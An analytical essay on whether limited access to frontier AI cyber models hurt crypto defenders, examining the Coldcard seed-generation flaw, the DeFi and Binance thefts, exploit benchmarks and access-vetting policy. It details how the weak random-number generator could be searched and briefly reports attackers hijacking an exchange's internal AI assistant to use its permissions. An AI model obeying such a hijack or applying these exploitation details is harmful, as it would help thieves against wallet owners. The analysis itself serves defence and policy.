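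The choice of benchmarks may account for some of the rest. *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, whose questions developers cannot have seen. The paper describes its data as imperfect. Private tests may also overstate the lag, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and poor hosting can make open-weight models look worse than they are.

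A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much worse a model is. When progress is slow, a six-month lag may hardly be noticeable. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI cautioned that its estimate did not show whether open-weight models would soon repeat them. The simulated attack that GPT-5.6 Sol usually finished in OpenAI's testing also had 32 steps. If it was the test AISI used, the best open-weight model of June typically got only about a third of the way through it.

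Still, a model some months behind the frontier could do valuable work in August. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks. Fireblocks, a well-funded custody company, said in April that it had used Opus 4.6 to find flaws no earlier audit had caught, and Zcash's engineers had used the model too. By that measure, a volunteer with an open-weight model had roughly the same capability in the summer as Fireblocks had in the spring. The comparison is rough because AISI was testing attacks on practice targets, and the Red Team's main model was Kimi K3, which AISI had not yet tested.

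Thieves could use the same models. In a 29 October report, Epoch AI described giving GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published in its code but not yet delivered to users. The model turned fixes for six releases into working exploits that needed only one click from the victim, for about $1,000 each. Many Bitcoin wallets publish their fixes in the same way, and their users often take longer to install them than a browser does.

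## Whether limited access left defenders behind: three thefts examined

Thieves were robbing wallets and exchanges long before language models existed, so a theft is not in itself evidence that attackers had better AI than defenders. A loss supports the claim of a defensive gap only if all of the following are true:

1. The attackers used AI to find or exploit the weakness.
2. A model that the defenders could not get would have found the weakness for them.
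3. The defenders would have acted on the finding before the thieves took the money.

The signatories of the open letter claimed that attackers faced no limits while defenders did, so the test requires that attackers used AI. Stronger models might well have prevented losses even where attackers didn't use AI, but that is an argument for better tools in general. A theft that fails the test doesn't disprove the signatories' claim, since thieves rarely explain how they worked.

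### How Coldcard's random numbers became predictable

The chip in a Coldcard contains a hardware random number generator, which produces unpredictable numbers. Coinkite designed the wallet to make every seed phrase from those numbers, but for more than five years many Coldcards used a simple formula instead.

The error dates from March 2021. According to Coinkite's *Technical Deep Dive into the Entropy Issue* (2026), the company wanted to replace its own code for elliptic curves, the mathematics behind Bitcoin's keys, with the well-tested library that Bitcoin Core uses. It added a second library, libNgU, to connect the first to the rest of the device's software. The Bitcoin Core library was a sound choice, but during the migration Coinkite also moved seed phrase creation to a function in libNgU.

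That function got its numbers from another function, rng_get. Coldcard's software includes MicroPython, a compact version of the Python programming language, which has two versions of rng_get. One reads the hardware generator and the other runs a formula called Yasmarang. A setting determines which version goes into the finished program. Coinkite had written its own code for the hardware generator, so it set this to zero, thinking that would leave out both versions, but zero selected Yasmarang.

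libNgU contained a check that should have stopped the build (the step that turns source code into a working program) if no hardware generator was available. But the check tested only whether the setting existed. A setting of zero exists, so the build went through. Coinkite's own hardware code was also in the finished program, where less important features used it. The developer who had written that code did not know that Yasmarang was in there too.

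Block's *Predictable RNG Fallback and 32-Bit Reseed in COLDCARD Firmware*, which the payments company's engineers published on 30 July, explains that Yasmarang's starting values came from part of the chip's serial number, a counter that restarts every millisecond, and the device's clock. Yasmarang calculates every later number from those values. Anyone who can work out the starting values, and how many numbers the device had already drawn, can reproduce the seed phrase on another computer.

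The wallet checked its random numbers, but the checks could not detect this. One rejected a number that was identical to the one before it, and another rejected a seed with too few different bytes. Yasmarang's output passes both because it looks random. The wallet then scrambled the result with a hash function, but this didn't help because the same input always gives the same output, so a thief can run the same function on every candidate.

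### What 40 bits means

Engineers measure unpredictability in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities a thief has to try. Coinkite had aimed for 128 bits but estimated that seeds from two older models, the Mk2 and Mk3, had about 40.

- 128 bits: 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities
- 40 bits: 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion possibilities

A thief whose computers could test a million candidates a second would get through all the 40-bit possibilities in less than 13 days, but would need about 10²⁵ years for the 128-bit ones. The thief doesn't need access to the device, because the computers can derive the Bitcoin addresses each candidate would produce and look for them on the public blockchain.

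The figure of 40 bits depends on what the thief knows. Block reached a similar upper limit, just under 2⁴⁰·⁷, by assuming that the thief knew the serial number and had to try every value of the counter and the clock. But on the older models the clock may have shown the same time at every start. The thief would then have to try only the counter's 80,000 values, which would take the same computers a tenth of a second. Even if the thief also knew nothing about the serial number, there would be at most 2³² possibilities (about 4.3 billion), which would take 72 minutes to try. All these figures also assume that the thief knows how many numbers the device had drawn earlier. Block had not tested any of this on real devices when it published.

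Newer models (the Mk4, Mk5 and Q) were better protected, but how much better is disputed. They mixed in data from two extra security chips, and Coinkite estimated the result at about 72 bits, which would take the same computers 150 million years to search. Block found that the software kept only 32 bits of the added data, so a thief who could reconstruct everything else would again face only 4.3 billion possibilities. CoinLab notes that nobody has independently confirmed the 72-bit estimate.

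Some owners had added their own randomness by rolling dice, which Coldcard allows, and Coinkite said that seeds made with at least 50 private rolls were not at risk from this flaw. Each roll of a fair die adds about 2.6 bits, so 50 rolls supply about 129 bits, slightly more than the original target.

### The thefts

The 41-minute sweep took 1,082.65 BTC from the first 1,200 or so addresses, and several more waves followed. The financial firm Galaxy counted 1,367.05 BTC taken from 4,585 addresses in the first three waves and about 448.7 BTC from 709 addresses in a fourth on 3 August, according to WuBlockchain's *Coldcard's Five-Year Vulnerability*.

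Together, these make 1,815.75 BTC. Galaxy later gave a slightly lower total of 1,778.84 BTC, worth about $112.7 million, from more than 8,600 addresses. Galaxy had been removing false positives, which may explain the difference. Fortune had reported $116 million in early August.

Galaxy identified the victims from patterns in the transactions, such as identical fees and how the coins were later gathered together. It did not confirm that each address belonged to a Coldcard owner, but the patterns are fairly convincing. During the fourth wave there were about 13.8 suspicious transfers per block, compared with 0.3 in a period before the thefts, and none of the coins had reached its address before Coinkite released the faulty software. Coinkite's own records are much less complete. By mid-November it had matched about 300 support requests to 242 customer accounts, and it accepts that the real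 number of victims is probably higher.

Galaxy thought that the same operator was probably behind the first two waves. In the third, the transactions were built differently and the coins went to different kinds of address, so either the original thief had changed tools or somebody else had started using the flaw.

### Whether the Coldcard thieves used AI

In its first technical account, written within days of the thefts, Coinkite said that its code had always been public, so "we have to assume that someone used AI" to review old versions and came across the flaw. The company had only just learned of the error itself when it made this assumption.

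By November Coinkite was more careful. Its 18-page postmortem, quoted in *Coldcard's $112 Million Bitcoin Flaw Hid for Five Years* (Faisal, 2026), calls AI use "a plausible hypothesis, not an attribution". The company does not know who the thieves were or how they found the flaw. In August, WuBlockchain had found no evidence of AI use.

The postmortem mentions the suggestive coincidence that the thefts began two days after Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, which later became the Bitcoin Red Team's main model. Two days would be little time to find the flaw, work out the likely starting values, run the search and prepare more than a thousand thefts. It isn't impossible, since the developers in Bitcoin Optech's report reproduced the attack quickly, but they already knew what the flaw was. Labs also released so many models in 2026 that a theft on almost any date would have followed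 some release by a few days.

If the thieves did use Kimi K3, the case would support only part of what the signatories wanted. Coinkite could have downloaded the same model on the same day, but would have had only two days to use it. Early access to an equally good model in the spring might have made up for that. Relaxing the safeguards on models already on sale would have helped only if those safeguards had kept Coinkite from finding the flaw, which the company has not said. In August it said that "both attackers and defenders have the same AI tools".

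### Whether a better model would have found the flaw

At least 15 independent reviews between 2021 and 2026 missed the error. Several of the searches before and after the thefts used AI, and their results conflict.

| Who ran it | Model or tool | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rob Hamilton | OpenAI's Cybersecurity Harness | May–June 2026 | 85 possible issues, but not this one |
| Coinkite | "One of the best available" models, not named | A few weeks before the thefts | Nothing serious |
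| Coinkite | Kimi K3, Claude Fable and Codex 5.6 | After the thefts | None caught it |
| A community user | Claude Code | After disclosure | Found in about 8 minutes, by the user's account |
| A community user | GLM-5.2 | After disclosure | Found in about 20 minutes, by the user's account |

Hamilton's run fits poorly with the argument he later made. He was using an OpenAI tool, and Faisal mentions no refusals. The tool failed to detect the problem that mattered, so it is not clear that a looser filter would have changed the outcome, though a stronger model might have.

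Coinkite's run with Claude Fable is the closest thing to a test of a stronger model. Coinkite's *Adding to the Public Record on Our Ongoing Investigation* does not give a version number, but Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5. If Coinkite used Fable 5, the result would be fairly strong evidence that access to Mythos alone would not have been enough. The evidence would not be conclusive, because Fable's safeguards may have passed the work to an older model and Coinkite has some interest in showing that the flaw was hard to find.

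However, two users' results suggested that about $2 of AI review might have caught the error. That price is plausible for a run of 8 or 20 minutes, but the users may have known about the flaw beforehand, since both reported their results after Coinkite and Block had publicly explained it. WuBlockchain found that the users had not fully disclosed which version of the code they used or how they had set up the models. Nobody had independently reproduced either result.

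Knowing where to look helped greatly in this case. Reviewers had missed the error for five years, but once customers reported missing coins, Block and other researchers independently traced it within a day. A model asked whether the seed phrases really come from the hardware generator has only a short path through the code to check, while one asked to find anything wrong with a hardware wallet has thousands of other things to check. The broader search also turns up a programmer's comment that Coinkite has its own version of the random number code, which is more misleading because it is true.

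Users are probably more likely to report a run that finds a famous bug in eight minutes than one that finds nothing. Models also give different results from one run to the next. As a hypothetical example, if a model noticed the flaw in one run out of ten and each run cost $2, a company that tried once would have a 10% chance of finding the flaw, while one that spent $20 on ten runs would have about a 65% chance. Coinkite and the two users could therefore all be reporting honestly. This variation also suggests that an access programme should give a small company enough computing time to repeat its searches.

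Coldcard is not a clear case of harm from restricted access, whether or not the two reports are accurate. If they are, Coinkite could already use tools capable of finding the flaw, since neither GLM-5.2 nor Claude Code was restricted, but it lacked a good way of using them. If they are not, there is no public example of any model finding the flaw without help.

The flaw was hard to spot largely because it lay in how the build joined libNgU to MicroPython, two outside components that most reviewers had no particular reason to study. Coinkite's code and MicroPython's both looked correct. Earlier reviewers had confirmed that the finished program contained the hardware code, but had not traced whether seed creation ever reached it. A model that only reads source files can make the same mistake. An agent that builds the program and checks which function ended up in it has a much better chance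 of catching the error, and Coinkite now advises other companies to test their AI reviews on these joins between components.

Ordinary engineering could have caught the error too. In *When random.bytes() runs but doesn't work*, the Lightning developer Dusty Daemon (2026) went through the history of Coldcard's code and found the two changes responsible. One altered 1,534 lines and was described only as "runs". The other altered about 1,000 lines and was labelled "x". Changes that large are hard to review with so little explanation. Dusty Daemon guesses that a frustrated programmer changed the setting to get rid of an error message, but nobody else has confirmed this, and Coinkite gives a different reason.

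Coinkite's repair included a small automatic check that fails the build unless rng_get comes from the company's own hardware code. The check requires no AI, and running it in 2021 would have exposed the mistake before any customer received the software.

### Whether Coinkite could have acted in time

If a restricted model had found the flaw in June, Coinkite could have repaired the software quickly, since in July it shipped corrected versions for every affected device within about a day of learning the cause. But the fix would have protected only new wallets, and Coinkite could not have asked existing owners to move their coins without revealing that their seed phrases were weak.

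After such an announcement, thieves could have compared the old and new code and started their own search. Something like this probably happened in August. The fourth wave, which accounts for about a quarter of the coins in the combined count, came four days after Block published a detailed explanation, so whoever carried it out did not need to discover anything.

An early warning would still have helped a lot. About 60% of the stolen coins were taken in the first sweep, before any owner had been warned. With a few weeks' notice, Coinkite could have prepared the new software and instructions and chosen a good time to publish them. It would also have had time to work out which of its devices were affected. Instead, it first said that the Mk4, Mk5 and Q appeared to be safe, then had to correct itself.

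Coinkite could also have asked other companies for help. On 1 August Swan, a Bitcoin financial services company, paused some withdrawals to addresses that its customers had labelled as Coldcard wallets. This kept more coins from arriving in wallets that might already be compromised. Swan acted at short notice and could not tell from the labels which model or software version a customer had. A coordinated disclosure would have let several companies prepare the same measure in advance.

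Some owners would have lost money anyway, because a Coldcard is meant to sit in a drawer for years, many of the emptied addresses had long been inactive, and Coinkite has no control over its customers' coins. Still, Coldcard comes closer to meeting the timing condition than any of the others. A warning in June would probably have saved a large part of the $112.7 million, if any model available to anyone could have given it.

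### The April thefts from DeFi services

At the end of July, the security firm PeckShield ranked the Coldcard theft third among the year's crypto thefts, WuBlockchain reported. The two DeFi services ranked above it, Drift and KelpDAO, had each lost more than $280 million in April.

Neither of the big April thefts from DeFi resulted mainly from a mistake in a contract's code. Limited access to models would seem most likely to hold defenders back in finding such mistakes, since a model can read the contracts and repeatedly test attacks on a private copy of the blockchain. At Drift, the attackers spent months gaining people's trust and then got authorised signers to approve transactions in advance without understanding what the transactions would do. At KelpDAO, they interfered with the servers that supplied information to a bridge, a service that moves assets between blockchains. The bridge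 relied on a single verifier, so feeding it false information was enough to release the money.

TRM Labs linked both thefts to North Korea. Its analysts suspected that the country's hackers had begun to use AI for research and deception. They based this largely on the precision of the Drift operation, which required weeks of targeted manipulation and a close understanding of an obscure feature of the blockchain. North Korean groups had more often simply stolen private keys.

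The precision of an operation is a reasonable ground for suspecting that the attackers used AI, but it is weak evidence. Skilled people with enough time can also be precise, as the attackers who targeted Coinbase in 2019 were without any modern language model. Better evidence would include a seized computer, records from an AI company, or malicious code with clear signs of machine authorship.

It is also doubtful that a restricted model would have prevented these losses. A model that reads contracts would have found little wrong with a transaction signed by the proper people. It might have explained to the signers what they were about to approve, but that takes no special skill at finding exploits, and a public model could probably have done it. The KelpDAO theft is a better case for AI review, because a reviewer could see that relying on a single verifier is a weakness. But somebody would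 have had to include the bridge's configuration in the review, and the people in charge would have had to accept the drawbacks of changing it.

### What smart-contract tests measure

Controlled tests show more clearly what AI can do to contracts with faulty code. In December 2025 Anthropic published a study in which AI agents attacked copies of 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. The models' training data might have included the older thefts, so the researchers looked separately at contracts robbed after that data ended. Against those contracts, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together produced exploits that would have taken $4.6 million.

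The researchers also had agents search 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found two new vulnerabilities, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, so a thief would have made only about $200. Those models were a year old by the end of 2026, however, and their successors are far better at this work. A defender has to judge the same search differently because it earns them nothing, even when it saves a customer's deposit.

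In February 2026 OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm introduced EVMbench, a set of 120 vulnerabilities taken from 40 professional audits, with separate tasks for detecting, repairing and exploiting flaws. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at 72.2% of the exploit tasks, compared with 31.9% for GPT-5, which was about six months older. Models did less well at detection and repair, partly because an agent would sometimes stop looking after finding one flaw, which can be enough to steal funds but leaves an audit incomplete.

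These results support the signatories' argument about timing. If the success rate more than doubles in six months, a defender who gets each model half a year early can find many flaws that attackers using older models would miss. The tests don't show that any real defender lost money because it lacked access. Both studies came out before Mythos Preview, so they did not test the restricted models, and human auditors had already found every flaw in EVMbench. The scores also don't measure how many false alarms a maintainer would have to read through to find the real flaws.

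### Binance

In late October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, more than six times what TRM had counted for the whole industry in the first half of the year and more than 50 times the Coldcard losses. Binance had tried and failed to get access to Anthropic's restricted models, so the theft looks at first like a very costly result of that lack of access.

The way the thieves got in makes this theft a poor example. The FBI blamed North Korea, and Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of the exchange's own AI tools. A sham interview gives an attacker a believable reason to talk to an employee at length and to send files or links. A company's AI assistant may already have permission to read internal documents or run commands, and an attacker who hijacks it can use those permissions.

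AI was therefore part of the attack, but the attackers did not need a better model than Binance had. Security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post in November that only the hijacked tool was new and that the other steps needed no AI. The investigation's published findings contain no evidence that the thieves used a powerful model to find a flaw that Binance's weaker models had missed, which would have fit the signatories' argument better.

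Mythos might have helped a little. Binance could have used it to attack its own AI tool to see what an intruder could make it do, and the months of preparation would have left time to act on the results. But Binance was already testing its systems with Anthropic's public models, and the most useful protections against a hijacked assistant are fairly ordinary. The company can give the tool fewer permissions, keep it away from the systems that move money, and require several people to approve large transfers through a separate channel. A model that reads code well may detect that one of these protections is missing, but it can't stop an employee from trusting a recruiter.

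## The case for and against wider access, and who counts as a qualified defender

The security chiefs who spoke to Cointelegraph in early August agreed that defenders lacked the best models, but disagreed about what the labs should do. Jimmy Su of Binance accepted that a lab should restrict a new model at first and open it later. Coates of the Solana Foundation, a non-profit that supports the Solana blockchain, wanted labs to keep their restrictions but vet defenders faster. Cheetham of Blockchain Capital, a venture capital firm, wanted labs to open the models broadly. They differed mainly over whether a strong model helps thieves or defenders more, and how long a lab can keep one away from thieves.

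### Restrict first, then open

Su argued that a test period limits the harm a new model can do. This assumes that a lab can't know everything a model is capable of until outsiders use it, that a mistake does less harm when only a few vetted organisations have access, and that thieves have nothing as good in the meantime. Su conceded that the argument weakens as rival models spread. Su accepted the policy even though it worked against Binance, which had failed to get access to Anthropic's restricted models.

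*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the American security think tank CSIS, says most assessments suggest that China already has comparable models or will have them in slightly less than a year. Even if the Chinese state has such a model, an ordinary thief would still need public weights or a stolen account to use it. Still, the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that controlled access may gain time but is unlikely to last or to be enough on its own.

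Supporters of a test period reply that even a short delay helps if defenders use it. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) calls the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and compares it to a Covid-19 lockdown. China kept the virus out for about two years, but its vaccines were weaker than Western ones and many old people never took them, so a wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended. A crypto project outside the test group benefits from the buffer only if somebody inside the group scans its code.

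The spread of rival models also weakens the case for access. If a free Chinese model could find everything that Mythos can, restricting Mythos would no longer stop thieves, but a wallet developer would no longer need it either. The developer might still prefer an American model for convenience, or because customers distrust Chinese software. Restrictions hinder both thieves and defenders most when Mythos is far ahead of the freely available models.

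### Keep the restrictions but vet faster

Coates's position makes sense if safeguards stop some thieves and if waiting hurts defenders more than the rules themselves do. The lab would keep its protections and lose only some staff time. But it would have to recognise defenders quickly, which would make its checks easier to fool.

One reply is that much of the evidence a lab would use to vet a maintainer is already public, including years of code and earlier vulnerability reports. A lab can also do most of its checking before an emergency. It could approve a maintainer for her own project on the first day, then widen her access after she has reported a few flaws responsibly.

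Hamilton's case is harder for Coates to answer. Faster vetting helps only if approval reliably changes what the model will do, and Hamilton would just have met the same refusal sooner.

The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, objects to the emphasis on tiers and considers finding and patching flaws more effective than sorting customers. Finding flaws depends partly on the tiers, because they determine who can use the best tools for it, but access protects nobody until someone repairs the software.

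Many attacks don't depend on software flaws. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) cites Verizon figures showing that about a quarter of incidents at companies with fewer than 1,000 employees involved a hacker exploiting a vulnerability. Models that are better at finding flaws would do little about most of the other incidents. Crypto companies may differ from other small businesses, although the April theft from Drift also relied heavily on deceiving people.

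### Open the models broadly

Cheetham argued that defenders outnumber skilled attackers, so opening the models would help the honest side more. The conclusion needs four premises:

1. More people want to protect crypto software than have the skill to rob it.
2. With a strong model, the larger group finds flaws faster than the smaller one.
3. Maintainers repair those flaws before thieves find them too.
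4. The model does not create large numbers of newly capable thieves.

The first premise is plausible, though nobody has counted either group. The fourth is the most doubtful. The BIS, an international institution owned by central banks, estimates that an attack using cheaper models such as Grok or DeepSeek can cost as little as $50 to $100, and expects falling costs to make attacks easier for less skilled people. If the model supplies the skill, the number of skilled attackers before its release doesn't reliably predict the number afterwards.

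Someone on Cheetham's side could reply that the same model also turns ordinary developers into competent auditors, and that there are far more developers than thieves. But outnumbering thieves may not be enough, because ten volunteers who run one model on one wallet will mostly find the same flaws, while a single thief can scan 500 wallets and rob the weakest. Volunteers can reduce the duplication by attacking the code in different ways, as Calle recommended.

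The number of flaws also matters. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* treats this as an open question, along with whether AI will find the subtler ones. If a wallet has five serious flaws, many defenders working on it might remove them all. If it has 500, and each new model reveals another 20, thieves can keep finding unrepaired ones.

Powerful companies in the wider AI industry took a similar view to Cheetham's. On 24 July, when the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla, the security firm CrowdStrike and others signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argued that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models with "comparable capabilities", and that public weights let many teams find and repair flaws. They admitted that a developer loses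 control of the weights once it publishes them.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, answered on 27 July. He also opposed a ban, but did not accept that "broad access to capabilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers", and thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, for example, he said a capable model might help someone quickly turn a dangerous virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years. He wanted developers to test all sufficiently capable models before release and decide based on the results.

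The signatories wrote that defenders need comparable models and that open models broaden defence. Both can be true even if attackers gain more, so Amodei was answering a stronger claim than the signatories had made. Cheetham's argument does depend on that stronger claim, so Amodei's objection applies more directly to Cheetham than to Nvidia.

How well Amodei's biology example applies depends on the software. It fits poorly when an exchange can repair its own servers overnight. It fits Coldcard better, because thousands of owners each had to act, much as people do when a population is vaccinated. Before release, a lab can test how well a model finds and exploits flaws, but not how soon owners of old devices will act.

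Cheetham's proposal is easier to defend for hosted models, which a lab could open in stages and restrict again if the results were bad.

Both sides had money at stake. Forlini (2026) points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that open models bring Nvidia more customers for its chips and give companies that build on other firms' models a cheaper option. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Amodei acknowledged that some people had accused the company of wanting a ban to protect its business.

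Academic research does not show whether AI favours attackers or defenders overall. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 ways in which AI may affect attack and defence, and concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer.

### Differential access

The idea behind trusted-access programmes is older than the crypto industry's request. In a May 2025 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, Ee, Kraprayoon and their co-authors coined the term "differential access" for shaping who can use AI's cyber abilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. This requires getting defenders to use a model as well as keeping it away from thieves.

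The 2025 report describes three approaches, and a lab chooses among them largely by how dangerous the model is. The lab promotes weaker models to everyone, vets users of riskier ones, and limits the riskiest to a select few. Defenders without access to the riskiest models can still benefit if the lab runs the model itself and gives them the results, as Anthropic later did with Zcash.

This scheme vets applicants on criticality, the harm a successful attack on them would cause, and maturity, their ability to use the model well and keep it from intruders. A large maker of operating systems scores high on both, while a water company may be critical but lack the staff to use a strong model safely. Independent researchers are usually competent, though not critical themselves, and the report describes their work on open-source software as valuable. It also predicts that they would be among the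 first to lose access if a model's abilities rose sharply, because they are numerous and hard to supervise. The open letter's signatories wanted independent developers to qualify as well as large companies, but models' abilities were rising sharply at the time.

Differential access therefore supports the signatories' general principle but does not make crypto a high priority. Ee and Kraprayoon would first protect energy, water, transport and communications, along with software that many sectors share. A cryptographic library used far beyond Bitcoin might qualify, but a Bitcoin-only wallet probably would not, even if it secures a lot of money.

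They also recognise that restricted access has drawbacks. It delays useful products, divides organisations into those with access and those without, and makes it hard for outsiders to check a lab's claims about a model they cannot use. Defenders who get access also need money, trained people and tools that fit their work. A volunteer with access to Mythos, for example, may have no time to repair the flaws it finds.

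Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to organise and help pay for this work. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, calls the labs' own programmes important but limited, and proposes a federal one. A public programme could admit people whom a lab has no commercial reason to serve. But after the June order, foreign developers would have reason to doubt that an American government programme would admit them or let them stay.

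### A worked example of the race

A simple model shows how the three positions depend on each other's assumptions. Suppose a wallet has one serious flaw. Attackers find it at rate a per month, defenders find it at rate d per month, and a fix takes T months once defenders have found it. The rates below are invented for illustration.

The owners keep their money only if the defenders find the flaw first, which has probability d/(a + d), and the attackers then fail to find it during the T months of repair, which has probability e^(−aT). The chance of loss is therefore:

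1 − [d/(a + d)] · e^(−aT)

If a and d are both 0.1 a month, either side searching alone would take ten months on average to find the flaw. With a two-month fix, defenders have a 50% chance of finding it first and then an 82% chance of finishing the repair before attackers find it too. The owners therefore keep their money in about 41% of cases.

Now suppose that a new AI model doubles the search rate of whoever has it.

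| Who has the new model | a | d | T (months) | Chance of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 59% |
| Defenders only | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 45% |
| Both sides | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 66% |
| Both sides, with faster fixes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 55% |
| Attackers only | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 78% |

Perfect vetting would give the lowest chance of loss in the table, 45%. Giving the model to everyone is worse than giving it to nobody, because defenders are no more likely to find the flaw first, but attackers search faster while it is being repaired. That supports Amodei's doubt. But if thieves already have an equally good model, the chance of loss is 78% if the model is withheld from defenders and 66% if it is opened. Cheetham's policy could therefore be wrong in the month a model is released and right a year later, which is roughly what Su said.

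The larger number of defenders Cheetham describes would also have to find many more flaws. If the attackers' rate doubles, the defenders' rate must slightly more than triple, to about 0.31 a month, just to keep the chance of loss at 59%. A longer wait for approval also increases the risk, which is Coates's concern. At their original rate, attackers have about a 10% chance of finding the flaw during a defender's month-long wait, and less than 1% during a two-day wait.

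The example treats each side as a single searcher with a constant rate of discovery, and treats the two searches as independent. In practice, a thief and a defender with the same model may find the same flaw in the same week. The example also assumes that the thief always steals immediately on finding the flaw, and that the repair reveals nothing until it is finished and then protects everyone at once. It further assumes that somebody eventually finds the flaw. Many real flaws stay hidden until the product is obsolete, so the percentages are probably too high for an ordinary bug.

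T is easy to underestimate because it includes checking the report, writing and releasing the fix, and getting people to install it. For a flaw like Coldcard's, it also includes moving the money. With T at 12 months and the original search rates, the chance of loss is 85%. A better model that doubled the defenders' rate would lower it only to 80%.

Better searching may also lengthen T. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models repair as a queue that grows whenever valid reports arrive faster than people can fix them. An overloaded team also gets worse at picking out urgent reports. In the example above, if doubling the defenders' discoveries stretched the average fix from two months to about five, the benefit would disappear. Faghani simulated 260 connected systems in which AI had made discovery eight times faster. Doubling repair capacity gave a risk score of 0.66, compared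 with 0.83 for weakening the connections between systems. Faghani chose most of the parameters instead of measuring them, so the direction of the result is more useful than the scores.

Other models also treat repair as a separate constraint. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) identifies discovery and patching capacity as distinct bottlenecks, and assumes that a flaw attracts more attackers once some begin to exploit it. The later Coldcard thefts may have followed a similar pattern. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a case in which AI quadruples both the rate at which new vulnerabilities appear and the speed of attackers, while the defence stays the same. Successful exploits rise more than sixfold, from 2.06 to 13.23 per unit of time, because unrepaired flaws also accumulate.

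Modelling in 2022 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that a tool that only speeds up the discovery of flaws helps defenders, who can fix the flaws before release. It also suggested that a more creative tool that keeps finding new flaws may do more harm than good, because testing never ends. Frontier models look more like the creative kind, judging by the Orchard flaw, which expert reviewers had missed for four years. CSET called its modelling highly uncertain, but it too would prioritise getting users to install patches over writing patches faster.

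Attackers can also decide that a search isn't worth the trouble. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, use the same race to study attacks on AI systems, but let the attacker choose how much effort to spend after seeing the defences. The attacker gives up when

m · μ ≥ v · r / c

where m is the defenders' discovery rate and μ is the rate at which they repair a successful break-in. On the other side, v is what a working exploit earns per unit of time, r is the attacker's productivity and c is the cost of search effort. If AI halves the cost of searching, defenders must double the product of their two rates to deter the same attacker.

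The formula fits crypto badly in one respect, because it assumes that a thief earns more the longer a break-in lasts, so that a quick repair makes the attack less attractive. When a theft is as quick as the first Coldcard sweep, repairing the flaw afterwards removes very little of the thief's reward. Finding the flaw before thieves do is therefore more important for a wallet than for most systems.

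### Hard cases for a "qualified defender"

The 45% result holds only if labs limit access to defenders. Bitcoin Magazine's account of the open letter uses the word "qualified" without defining it, and a definition that works for Coinbase may not work for many of the people who maintain Bitcoin software.

If an applicant says she is a maintainer who has worked for years under a pseudonym, the lab needs to confirm it. She can prove it by signing a message with the key she uses to sign her software releases. Collecting legal names would make it easier to hold maintainers responsible for misuse, but it would also leave the lab with a list of people who maintain wallets, which criminals would want. An organisation that already pays her could vouch for her without revealing her name, if the lab trusted its checks. The 2025 report on differential access likewise suggests that an independent body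 could accredit experts on a lab's behalf.

When volunteers scan other people's code without being asked, a lab should judge them by how they handle the results rather than by whether the owner gave permission, since an abandoned project has nobody to give it. The lab could require private reporting, forbid tests on live systems and limit how many unverified findings one person may send out. It should also ask how volunteers store their findings, because someone who stole a collection like the Bitcoin Red Team's would have little need for a model to find vulnerabilities.

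An exchange with a poor security record probably needs help more than a well-run one, but it is also more likely to let an intruder into its account with the lab. The 2025 report recommends that everyone with direct access meet basic security standards, but gives priority to critical organisations with weak security, mainly by helping the specialist firms that serve them. The exchange could hire such a firm, or use a service that returns suggested repairs without letting customers instruct the model. An intruder at the exchange might still read the suggested repairs, but could not use the model to attack someone else's wallet.

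The objection to giving access to a developer in a sanctioned country has little to do with her conduct. American law may forbid a lab to serve her, and her government might force her to hand over what she finds. Neither concern applies in the same way to someone with the same passport who has lived in Berlin for ten years, so nationality alone is a crude test. In an August letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff, five senators asked how the administration would avoid cutting off foreign employees whom it had found to pose no security risk. That implies judging people individually. If the law bars the developer, a colleague elsewhere may be able to scan the project, but refusing any scan would also leave American users of her code exposed.

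Infiltrators are the hardest to exclude because they work to meet whatever test the lab sets. A contributor called Jia Tan spent more than two years earning a place among the maintainers of XZ Utils, a compression tool common on Linux systems, before adding a backdoor that a Microsoft engineer discovered in 2024. Jia Tan would have passed any test based on a public record of useful work. A lab could limit the damage by approving each person only for named projects. An infiltrator can already study and perhaps sabotage the project he has joined, so helping him with that code adds less danger than letting him use the model against any wallet. Enforcement would be imperfect, since he could rename code from elsewhere and present it as part of the approved project.

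| Criterion | Honest people it may exclude | How a dishonest applicant might meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | Maintainers who will not reveal their names | Use a stolen identity |
| Public record of work | Newcomers, and people who work on private code | Contribute patiently for years |
| Permission from the code's owner | Volunteers who scan abandoned projects | Join the project |
| Employer or sponsor | Unpaid developers | Get hired under a false name |
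| Good security record | Organisations that need the most help | Conceal earlier break-ins |
| Nationality or residence | Foreign maintainers of widely used code | Recruit a local accomplice |
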